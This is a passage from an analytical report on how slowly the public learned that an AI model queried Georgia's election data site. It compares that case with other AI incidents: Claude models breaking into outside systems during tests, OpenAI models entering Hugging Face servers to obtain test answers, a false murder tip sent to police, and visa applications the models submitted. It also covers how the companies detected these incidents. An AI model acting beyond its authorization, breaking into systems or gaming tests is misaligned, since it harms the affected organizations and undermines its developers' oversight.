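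Officials at the State Department and the Philadelphia police spoke publicly about the visa applications and the false tip, though neither incident involved a break-in. Those incidents affected the agencies more than a request for totals did, because public employees had to deal with false material. Still, the officials evidently did not think a system had to be breached before they could tell the public about an incident.

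The office's record fits its apparent rule of disclosing incidents that involve personal data, but it also fits a less flattering rule of disclosing incidents that outsiders have already noticed. In 2024 the office opened a website for cancelling voter registrations that briefly displayed voters' personal details, including driver's license numbers and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. ABC News' *Georgia website that lets people cancel voter registrations briefly displayed personal data* reported that a spokesperson acknowledged the error the next day and said the office had fixed it within an hour. The office may have spoken quickly because personal data was involved, but outsiders had also noticed the problem, so it could not have kept quiet for long. In 2026 no personal data was at stake and, until late October, no outsider had connected the incident to Georgia. Because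 the two cases differ in both respects, they don't show which mattered more to the office.

Voters had reason to care that an AI agent had acted on their own election office's website without being asked, even though it took nothing private. Georgians were about to elect people who would make decisions about AI, and Wickert and Groves noted a survey by their newspaper in which majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the state supported more regulation of it.

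### Information or needless alarm

The office had good reason to worry about causing alarm. Confidence in Georgia's elections was already under strain in 2026, as WABE's *Fight over Georgia voting system escalates ahead of November elections* (2026) describes. In January, the FBI had seized more than half a million ballots from the 2020 election, and legislators had postponed a ban on the QR codes that the state's machines use to tally votes. A headline about AI and voter data could easily have started a rumor that a machine had changed votes.

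An earlier pre-election warning from the same office had also gone badly. In 2018, when Brian Kemp was both Secretary of State and a candidate for governor, the office accused the state Democratic Party of attempted hacking two days before the vote. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that the attorney general's office closed the resulting investigation without finding evidence to justify a prosecution. Kemp's side replied that the office had been right to refer the matter to law enforcement.

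This episode shows why officials shouldn't accuse people before the facts are known, but it is a weak reason to withhold a factual notice. In October 2026 the office knew who had accessed the website, because Anthropic had come forward, and it soon had good reason to think that the registration system was safe. It could have said both in one announcement.

Staying silent also only delayed the alarming headline until the last full week before Election Day, when the office had to respond to other people's accounts of what had happened. The office may have hoped that nobody would link the incident to Georgia, but that was risky because Anthropic and the White House both knew Georgia was involved, and Anthropic had already published a description of the case.

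Raffensperger's own view of trust points towards disclosure. As the last week of early voting began, he was preparing 20 risk-limiting audits, a state record. In such an audit, officials check randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. "We built a system that people can verify," he told 95.5 WSB, and he said that audits are "the way that you build trust". Voters could not verify his office's judgment about Claude while they did not know that Claude had accessed the election data.

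Kemp, by then governor, said he was "still very confident in our elections process" and that voting machines are not connected to the internet and officials check them publicly and seal them before the election, according to 95.5 WSB's *Gov. Kemp reassures Georgia voters after AI bot accesses public election data* (2026). He referred reporters back to Raffensperger for details. In these remarks, he did not address the delay or say when he had learned of the incident. His points about the machines were also true on 9 October, and making them public then would have answered the most alarming rumor before it started.

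### Why the office was best placed to speak

The office ran the website, held its logs and could say with authority that the registration system was separate. It had established ways to reach voters and county election officials. Anthropic could describe what its model had done, but Georgians had little reason to trust an AI company about the safety of their records. The White House had only second-hand knowledge of the state's systems. Once Anthropic had published its report, the office could have told voters most of what mattered by confirming that the website was its own.

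Each party also had its own interests to consider.

| | What it stood to gain from an early announcement | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia's office | The chance to give the first account and correct errors before early in-person voting | A quiet start to voting, and the possibility that the story never came out |
| Anthropic | Protection from the charge that it had hidden the state's name | An election story about its model |
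| The administration | Evidence that its demands for disclosure had results | Very little |

It was easy for administration officials to ask for an announcement, because the office would have faced most of the consequences if it had frightened voters, and the administration almost none. This makes the office's caution understandable, but the office was also responsible for keeping Georgia's voters informed about their elections.

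### What happened in Georgia afterwards

By early December, no legislative hearing, records request, formal complaint or new official review in Georgia had become public. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* (2026) mentioned a "cybersecurity review" triggered by the incident, but this was most likely the inquiry the office had already carried out. The lack of visible consequences is not strong evidence that Georgians were satisfied, because the election dominated the news within days, the legislature does not normally convene until January, and people who request records often say nothing about it until they have them.

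A records request for the office's correspondence from 8 to 25 October could show what the White House asked for and when, whether Georgia asked Anthropic to keep its name private, and what day the office concluded that voters had nothing to fear. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution used Georgia's Open Records Act to obtain 395 pages of case files after the 2018 investigation ended.

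## Disclosure rules and earlier cases as measures of the delay

Neither Anthropic nor Georgia's office appears to have broken a law by not telling voters about the Claude query. The White House demanded openness with the public but named no penalty. The two most relevant statutes, Georgia's breach-notification law and California's SB 53, deal with much more serious events. Other incidents are a better measure of the delay than these rules. Compared with those incidents, Anthropic probably took a typical time to find the query and a rather long time to report it to the state. The 17 days that then passed before Georgia was named were unusual for a public agency.

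### The White House demand of 9 October

The SI Force told Anthropic to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" in a statement printed by Curi and colleagues. It also expected Anthropic to immediately offer remediation services to the affected entities and any Americans who had been harmed. It said that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

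The task force called this process "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored it. It set no deadline in days and did not define "incident". Companies had some reason to take the warning seriously, because one of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. But the warning was a statement to the press, not a regulation, and the task force cited no law that a company would break by failing to report an incident.

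The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, two days after early in-person voting opened in Georgia. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter that day and discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, had yet to build the system through which AI companies would report incidents. The 120-day period for settling the government's approach ends on 12 February 2027. So the administration was demanding immediate reports before it had a regular channel for receiving them.

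The White House's demand covered notice to the affected entity, remedy, and "full" transparency. In Georgia's case, Anthropic had given notice a day before the statement, and there was little to remedy because the state could have lost at most a fee. Anthropic was only partly transparent with the public, because its report left out the names. If "full" transparency included the names, Anthropic fell short for 16 days. But the White House did not name Georgia either, so it may not have meant to require names. The statement was addressed to companies and placed no duty on Georgia's office.

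It would also be unfair to judge what Anthropic did in September by a demand made in October. But the SI Force referred to an earlier memorandum of understanding with AI companies, probably the accord that the companies' chief executives signed at the White House in late September, which President Trump called "morally binding". If that accord already called for prompt reports, Anthropic's wait until 9 October would be harder to defend.

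### Georgia's breach-notification law

The Georgia Personal Identity Protection Act covers businesses that trade in personal information and, with some exceptions, state and local agencies, very likely including the Secretary of State's office. An agency must notify Georgia residents if an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if it reasonably believes one has. It must give notice "without unreasonable delay", but the law sets no deadline in days.

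The law defines personal information narrowly, generally as a person's name together with something an identity thief could use, such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number or a usable bank card number. The definition excludes information that a government lawfully makes available to the public from its records.

The Claude query did not meet this test because the counts the company spokesperson described to Wickert and Groves contain no names or license numbers. It makes no difference whether the state had authorized the access or whether Claude should have paid. Even if Claude had copied the entire voter list that Georgia sells, with every name and address, the law would probably not have required a notice.

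The law is meant for events like an error the same office made in October 2015. The office sent discs containing the Social Security numbers and birth dates of more than six million voters to twelve organizations, including news outlets and political parties. The public learned of the error the next month through a lawsuit.

When the law applies, the agency has to notify the people whose data was taken, but not the general public. If more than 100,000 people are affected, however, the agency may replace individual notices with a combination of email, a prominent notice on its website and an announcement to statewide media. A breach of the full voter registration system would therefore probably have led to a public announcement.

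The law placed no duty on Anthropic either. A business that keeps personal data for an agency must tell the agency about a breach within 24 hours, but Anthropic kept no data for Georgia. A 2021 Georgia law requires agencies to report serious cyberattacks to the state's emergency management director, but those reports are confidential, so voters would not have learned of the access from them.

### California's SB 53

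SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, is aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and is one of them. The law requires such a company to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
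- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

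Nobody was hurt in the Georgia case, which rules out the first and third definitions, and the unpaid fee was far below $1 billion. The fourth definition is the closest, because Claude did something nobody had asked it to do. But nothing made public suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic about it, and a request for voter totals does not show a higher risk of catastrophe, so the case did not trigger the law. The law may not cover the cases in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems either, since Anthropic reported no injuries and found no attempt to hide what the models had done.

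A developer has 15 days from discovering a qualifying incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Neither rule requires the developer to tell the public or another state whose website was involved. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office is to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

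California's 15-day limit is still a useful comparison. If Anthropic discovered the Georgia case on 28 September, a 15-day limit would have run out on 13 October. Anthropic told Georgia on 8 October, after 10 days. A company that took 10 days to report a far more dangerous event to California would have been within the law.

### The dates of comparable AI incidents

Five other cases from 2026 have dates firm enough to compare with Georgia's. Three are break-ins, or groups of break-ins, that AI models carried out during their developers' work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described how Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

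In the best-known break-in, models that OpenAI was testing got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the events in order, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the technical steps to the minute.

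Anthropic reported the other two cases, among others, in October. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while it was making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates. In the other, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department.

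| Incident | Happened | Company discovered it | Affected organization notified | First public account | Organization publicly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude break-ins | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Not by Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Not by Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | 11 July, after earlier outside access from 26 May | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
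| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 9 October, by the police |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 9 October, by a State Department official |
| Georgia query | Not public | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 25 October |

The next table lists the intervals between these dates. Where a source gives only a month or "late September", the interval is a range.

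| Incident | From the event to discovery | From discovery to notification | From notification to public identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude break-ins | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | Not identified by Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude break-in | 6 to 8 months | Unknown, but under 6 weeks | Not identified by Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | 9 days from 11 July, or 55 from 26 May | Same day | Already public |
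| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Visa applications | 16 to 22 weeks for May, 3 to 9 weeks for August | 8 to 17 days | 1 day |
| Georgia query | Unknown | 8 to 17 days | 17 days |

### The time to discovery

Anthropic took at least three weeks to discover each of these incidents and at least six months to discover the oldest, the January break-in. The delay in the Georgia case almost certainly falls within that range. Mythos 5 came out in June, so even a query made several weeks before its release would have gone unnoticed for less time than that break-in.

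A delay that is normal for Anthropic can still be too long. Before the Georgia case was known, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 September that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had begun its review only two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

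The dates support Casar on the three months, and Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In its defense, Anthropic had searched for such cases without a complaint from any victim. The two organizations it had been able to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything.

That last fact helps explain the long delays. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intruders within days. The Philadelphia police had no reason to look for an AI model behind a tip that their system had flagged as spam, and Georgia's office is not known to have noticed the query before Anthropic called. When the affected organization sees nothing wrong, only the company that runs the model can discover the incident.

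OpenAI's record was not much better, depending on the start date used. Its models first reached the outside internet on 26 May, through a flaw in its systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it without realizing that its own models were responsible. OpenAI realized this only four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

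Faster discovery seems possible. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. But it made that estimate in hindsight and about a dramatic attack, and a single polite request for a token would be much harder to detect.

### The time to notification

Anthropic was slower to notify affected organizations in October than it had been in July. In July it identified all three break-ins on a Friday and contacted the organizations the following Monday. In October it told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it. If it discovered the Georgia query on the same day as the tip, it took ten days to notify Georgia.

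Anthropic contacted the police only a day before it contacted Georgia and the State Department, which is further evidence that it prepared its notices together rather than singling out Georgia.

What happened to the July report is a reasonable argument for taking longer than three days. In that report, Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. In September it withdrew much of this. It now thought the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and it said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. It partly blamed its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which had also led it to use the search that missed the fourth case.

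This supports taking time to explain publicly why a model misbehaved. It is a weaker reason to delay a private call to the affected agency, which mainly needs to know what the model did and when. Anthropic did not need to understand Claude's motives to tell Georgia that Claude had queried a database.

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full interval was 81 days, and Anthropic was unaware of the tip for all but nine of them. Most of the criticism therefore concerns detection, and the same may well be true of Georgia.

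A delay of nine or ten days is also short by the standards of data-breach law. US states that set a fixed deadline for telling people that their personal data was stolen commonly allow 30 to 60 days. The delay was longer than Anthropic's shortest, but it was not unusual.

Casar had asked Anthropic for its internal protocols for reporting incidents to affected parties and the government. The letter listed this among the questions the company had not fully answered and requested full responses by 15 September. On 9 September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learned about its models' behavior, with clear criteria for what it would report and when. Within weeks it found the Georgia query. A published time limit for notifying agencies would have given Georgians a definite standard to hold the company to.

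### The time to public identification

Georgia differs most from the other cases in how long it took for the affected agency to be named. The interval after Anthropic's notification was 17 days for Georgia, one day for the State Department, and two days for the Philadelphia police, who identified themselves. The police did not wait for Anthropic's report. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes a police statement that described the report as still to come.

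In all these cases the company left it to the affected organization to come forward. Axios noted in July that Anthropic had not named the three organizations whose systems its models had entered. OpenAI named Hugging Face after Hugging Face had already announced the attack. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had used accounts on four other services, but did not name the services. Its technical report calls one of the outside organizations "Organization 1".

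By this standard, Anthropic did nothing unusual when it left Georgia out of its October report. It had followed the same practice in July, when it published before reaching one of the three organizations. Withholding names lets a company describe an incident publicly before it has reached every victim, but the public may never learn who was affected if the victims say nothing.

That may be acceptable for a private company. A customer of one of the three unnamed organizations might disagree, especially since one break-in reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. But no comparable group had to make a decision by a fixed date, as Georgia's voters did.

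The comparison with Philadelphia and the State Department rests on only two agencies, and it is biased because the table omits any agency that stayed silent and that the press did not notice. Anthropic wrote that its cases involved federal, state and local agencies. The State Department, Georgia and Philadelphia are one of each, so they might be the full list, but there could be others that nobody has named. If there are others, Georgia was slower than the agencies that came forward quickly but faster than those that never did.

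### The Florida counties in 2016

Election officials have kept much more serious incidents quiet for much longer. In November 2016, shortly before the presidential election, Russian military intelligence officers emailed malicious software to more than 120 accounts used by Florida county election officials. The public did not learn that the attack had worked until April 2019, when Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference stated that the FBI believed the Russians had entered the network of at least one Florida county.

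The report did not name the county. In May 2019 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that there had been two, but that he had signed an agreement with the FBI not to identify them. Two days later, about two and a half years after the intrusion, the press named one as Washington County, a small county in the north of the state. In September 2020 the journalist Bob Woodward's book *Rage* identified the other as St. Lucie County, whose elections supervisor disputed the account.

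Part of the problem was that the FBI treated the owner of a hacked network as the victim, so it might inform a county without informing the state officials responsible for the election as a whole. In January 2020 the FBI changed its policy to notify a state's chief election official as well as local officials when it found an intrusion into election systems. The change did not require anyone to tell voters.

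In Georgia the information went straight to the chief election official's office and stopped there, at the same point where the FBI's policy ends.

The Florida case was far more serious than the Georgia one. In Florida a hostile government deliberately broke into county networks during a campaign to influence the election, although officials said this did not affect the vote count. In Georgia a company's model collected totals from a public website for a statistics project, and the company reported it. Voters therefore had a stronger claim to know about the Florida case, but the FBI also had reasons for secrecy there that did not apply in Georgia, such as protecting intelligence sources and an investigation of foreign spies.

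Georgia's 17-day delay therefore looks short next to Florida's, but that comparison does little to justify it. The Philadelphia police and the State Department are closer comparisons because they dealt with the same company in the same week over incidents that also involved no break-in. Both were publicly identified within two days. If Georgia had matched the slower of the two, voters would have known by 10 October, three days before early in-person voting began.

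## The criticism that voters should have been told before the election

No law required anyone to tell Georgians about the Claude query, so the criticism is a moral one, that the people who knew should have told voters sooner. It is fair about the length of the delay but weak on election security, because voters could have learned almost nothing from the incident about whether Georgia would count their ballots correctly. A better argument for early disclosure is that officials tend to keep more trust when they disclose awkward news themselves.

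### Who criticized the delay

The most direct criticism is Jeff Charles's *This Rogue AI Agent Helped Itself to Georgia’s Election Data* (2026), published on the conservative news site Townhall on 27 October, a week before Election Day. The full headline ends with the charge that "Nobody Told Voters for Weeks", and a one-line summary adds that the AI had no authorization and that the delay came before the midterms.

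The word "nobody" in Townhall's headline covers Anthropic, Georgia's office and the White House. "Weeks" is accurate, since the state had known for 17 days and Anthropic for longer. The headline leaves out Anthropic's report of 9 October. Townhall also tagged the article "Voter Data Breach", although the day before, Georgia's office had denied that there was any breach. The tag makes the silence look worse than it was, because people expect to be told quickly about stolen records.

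Curi and Isenstadt directed their criticism at Georgia. They ended their Axios article by saying it was now the state's turn to face criticism over disclosure. That may be their own judgment, but read literally, it describes the administration's displeasure with the state, and their only evidence for that is one unnamed source.

Among the journalists who covered the story in its first three days, one clearly criticized the delay, and a second did too if the Axios line is a judgment of its own. The unnamed source's remark that Georgia ignored requests to speak sooner also implies a complaint, but an anonymous person is hard to count as a critic on behalf of officials who have not spoken.

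Other journalists reported the timing without objecting to it. WSB-TV gave the dates on which Anthropic and the White House had contacted the state, so viewers could work out the delay. Tech Times UK gave the White House's earlier knowledge a subheading but attributed the complaint to Axios's source. Wickert and Groves quoted nobody who complained about the timing, and presented the story as part of a wider worry about AI agents accessing information without being asked.

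The Philadelphia police and Representative Greg Casar had also complained about delays, but in other incidents. Their complaints are relevant to Anthropic's general record but don't count as criticism of the delay in Georgia.

### The argument behind the criticism

The criticism can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI agent acted without authorization on an election website.
2. The people who knew about it stayed silent while voting approached.
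3. Voters needed the information to judge whether the election was secure.
4. So the silence was wrong.

Charles's headline and summary contain the first two premises almost word for word. Without a premise like the third, the delay might be no worse than an ordinary administrative delay. The argument also assumes that anyone with information voters need should release it promptly unless there is a good reason to wait.

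Claude acted without Anthropic's authorization, but Georgia says it did not need the state's. If so, the incident is mainly evidence about how well Anthropic controls its model. It would be evidence about the state's defenses if the state had barred Claude and Claude had got in anyway. Voters may care a great deal about Anthropic's control of Claude, but that is a separate matter from election security.

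The phrase "election website" can also mislead, because the Data Hub plays no part in casting or counting votes. Still, a Georgian who heard "Mythos" and "election data" together had some reason to fear something worse. In April, the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) had discussed reports that an earlier Mythos model could find software flaws that even the most experienced human experts would miss. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warned that such a model could let amateurs carry out attacks that once required a government's resources. The newer model had followed old instructions from an archived web page, but someone who remembered that warning might have assumed it had used those skills on Georgia.

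Critics are right that Georgia was not named, but they understate the timing problem when they say only that voting was approaching, since Georgians were already voting in person for most of the 17 days. Anthropic's report of 9 October is a good answer to anyone who accuses the company of hiding how its model behaves. The state's office cannot give a similar answer, because it had said nothing publicly before 25 October.

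### Whether voters needed the news to judge security

News helps people judge whether a system is secure only if they are more likely to hear it when the system is weak than when it is strong. Suppose a cautious Georgia voter thinks there is a 5% chance that the state's voting system has a serious weakness. The voter then learns that someone has broken into the voter registration system, and thinks such a break-in is ten times as likely if the voting system is weak. The odds of a serious weakness rise from 5 to 95 to 50 to 95, or a chance of about 34%. The voter might reasonably be angry to have learned something this important late.

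The Claude query should barely change the voter's estimate of about 5%, since a program can fetch totals from a public statistics site just as easily whether the state's voting system is weak or strong. The estimate might rise a little, because the old token instructions still worked and an office that leaves one forgotten route open may have left others. But that is weak evidence about the voting machines, which are offline, as FOX 5 Atlanta noted.

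National findings about election security gave Georgians better evidence of whether their votes were safe than a request for public totals did. According to the Brennan Center, a quarter of American votes in 2016 left no paper record, while by 2026 nearly every vote had one that officials could review by hand. States also require backups in case technology fails at a polling place, such as pre-printed ballots and paper lists of voters. But the federal government had withdrawn much of its support for election security over the previous year, and 75% of local election officials said that their state or local government had provided nothing extra to make up for the cuts. Georgia may be better or worse than the national average.

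The premise that voters needed this information to judge the election's security is therefore mostly false. But critics make a good point in reply, that the people who decided voters didn't need the information would themselves have had to explain it.

The state's position could also make an announcement seem premature before the office had finished its inquiry and unnecessary once the inquiry had found nothing sensitive. An office that reasoned this way would never announce an incident it considered harmless, so voters could not catch its mistakes. It could avoid this by publishing the result on the day the inquiry ended, which would give voters a settled account without a period of speculation.

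Because the election was so close, voters did lose one practical choice. Georgians who distrusted the voting machines could request a paper absentee ballot until 23 October, and the news came two days later. The query was not a good reason to switch to a paper ballot, but an anxious voter who would have switched anyway no longer could. In a more serious incident, the same delay would have mattered a great deal.

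### Early news and late news

Telling voters the truth becomes more urgent as an election approaches, because they are about to vote. But there is also less time to correct a false alarm, which makes one more dangerous.

The best-known example of the second danger comes from 2016. On 28 October, eleven days before the presidential election, FBI Director James Comey told Congress in a letter that the bureau had found emails that might be relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton. Nine days later, he wrote that the emails had not changed the bureau's conclusions. Many Americans had voted between the two letters, and people still disagree about whether the first affected the result. An official who remembers that episode might well hesitate to announce an incident that could turn out to be nothing. Unlike Comey's letter, though, the Claude query had no obvious connection to any candidate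 or party.

*Cyberattacks Shake Voters' Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party* (2025), by Ryan Shandler, Anthony DeMattee and Bruce Schneier, describes an experiment in which researchers showed Americans invented but realistic news reports of cyberattacks. People who saw the reports trusted the election less, even when the attack had hit a system unrelated to voting. This supports the worry that a headline about AI and voter data could do harm even if the facts were innocent. However, the reports in the study described attacks, and an announcement that a program had read public statistics should be less frightening.

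This finding would justify silence only if the silence was likely to last. If the news will come out anyway, officials can affect only when people hear it and from whom, and research on organizations in trouble suggests that both matter. Trial lawyers have long practiced "stealing thunder", which means revealing a weakness in their own case before the other side can. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested this tactic for organizations in *Stealing Thunder* (2005) and found that people considered an organization more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis than when someone else did. The size of the effect may be different for an election office, which is unlike the organizations that usually have public relations crises. But disclosing first would probably still help its credibility, because people who learn something from a reporter tend to ask why an official who already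 knew didn't tell them.

What officials include in the announcement matters too. In *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* (2025), John Carey and colleagues found that people in the United States and Brazil had more confidence in elections after reading factual information about how officials protect them. Georgia could have described its paper ballots and planned audits, among other protections. In April, the Brennan Center wrote that AI-assisted attacks were a serious threat, but that people who work in elections should be "equally vocal" about the protections they had built over ten years. It was discussing the threat in general, not how quickly an office should announce a particular incident.

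Guidance for election officials deals more directly with speaking before all the facts are known. The *Election Cyber Incident Communications Plan Template*, published in 2018 by Harvard's Belfer Center, a research center on security policy, advises officials to be open but careful. It says they should show that they are taking an incident seriously and describe what they are doing about it, but leave out details that the investigation may later change.

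Georgia's office could have followed this advice on 9 October with a very short statement. It might have said that Anthropic had reported one of its AI models collecting totals from the state's public statistics website, and that the voter registration system and voting machines are separate from that website. It might have added that it was checking its records and would publish what it found. The statement would have remained true even if the inquiry had gone badly, and it would have distinguished Anthropic's claims from those the office could vouch for itself.

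Some people could have read only the words "AI" and "voter" in an announcement on 9 October and decided not to vote. This is the argument for waiting, and the harm would have been real because a lost vote cannot be recovered after Election Day. But waiting only postponed that risk, and it left nine days before Election Day to reassure those people instead of 25.

Waiting until after 3 November would have avoided this risk, and the fear of causing alarm clearly justifies only that kind of delay. But waiting was also a gamble, because a reporter could have learned of the incident on 2 November, leaving the office one day to explain both the query and its own silence. If the news had come out after a close result, the losing side could have asked what else officials had withheld.

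A delay of a few days for checking was reasonable, but the evidence gives little support for one of 17 days. The studies do not show how much trust Georgia's office lost by waiting. The loss may have been small, because the incident was minor and Raffensperger's office answered questions as soon as it became public.

### Whether the election influenced the timing

Charles's summary places the delay "before midterms", which could lead a reader to suspect that somebody held the news back because of the election. An election office has an interest in a calm start to voting, which gives that suspicion a little support. But wanting to keep voters calm is different from trying to influence the result, and it is hard to see which candidates would have gained from hiding a request for voter totals.

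Anthropic published its description of the query 25 days before Election Day, which does not fit a plan to keep the story from the public until the election was over. Its usual practice of withholding names is enough to explain why it left Georgia out. It had followed that practice in July, when no election was involved.

The state's motives are harder to judge. The office confirmed the access to WSB-TV nine days before the vote, but this reveals little about whether it had intended, during the previous two weeks, to say nothing until after the election. Although an office with that intention would have had reason to refuse to comment, refusing would have looked worse than confirming the access once the story was about to come out.

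The office may have waited because it feared causing alarm, thought the incident was trivial, or hoped it would never become public. More than one of these explanations could be true, and different people in the office may have had different reasons.
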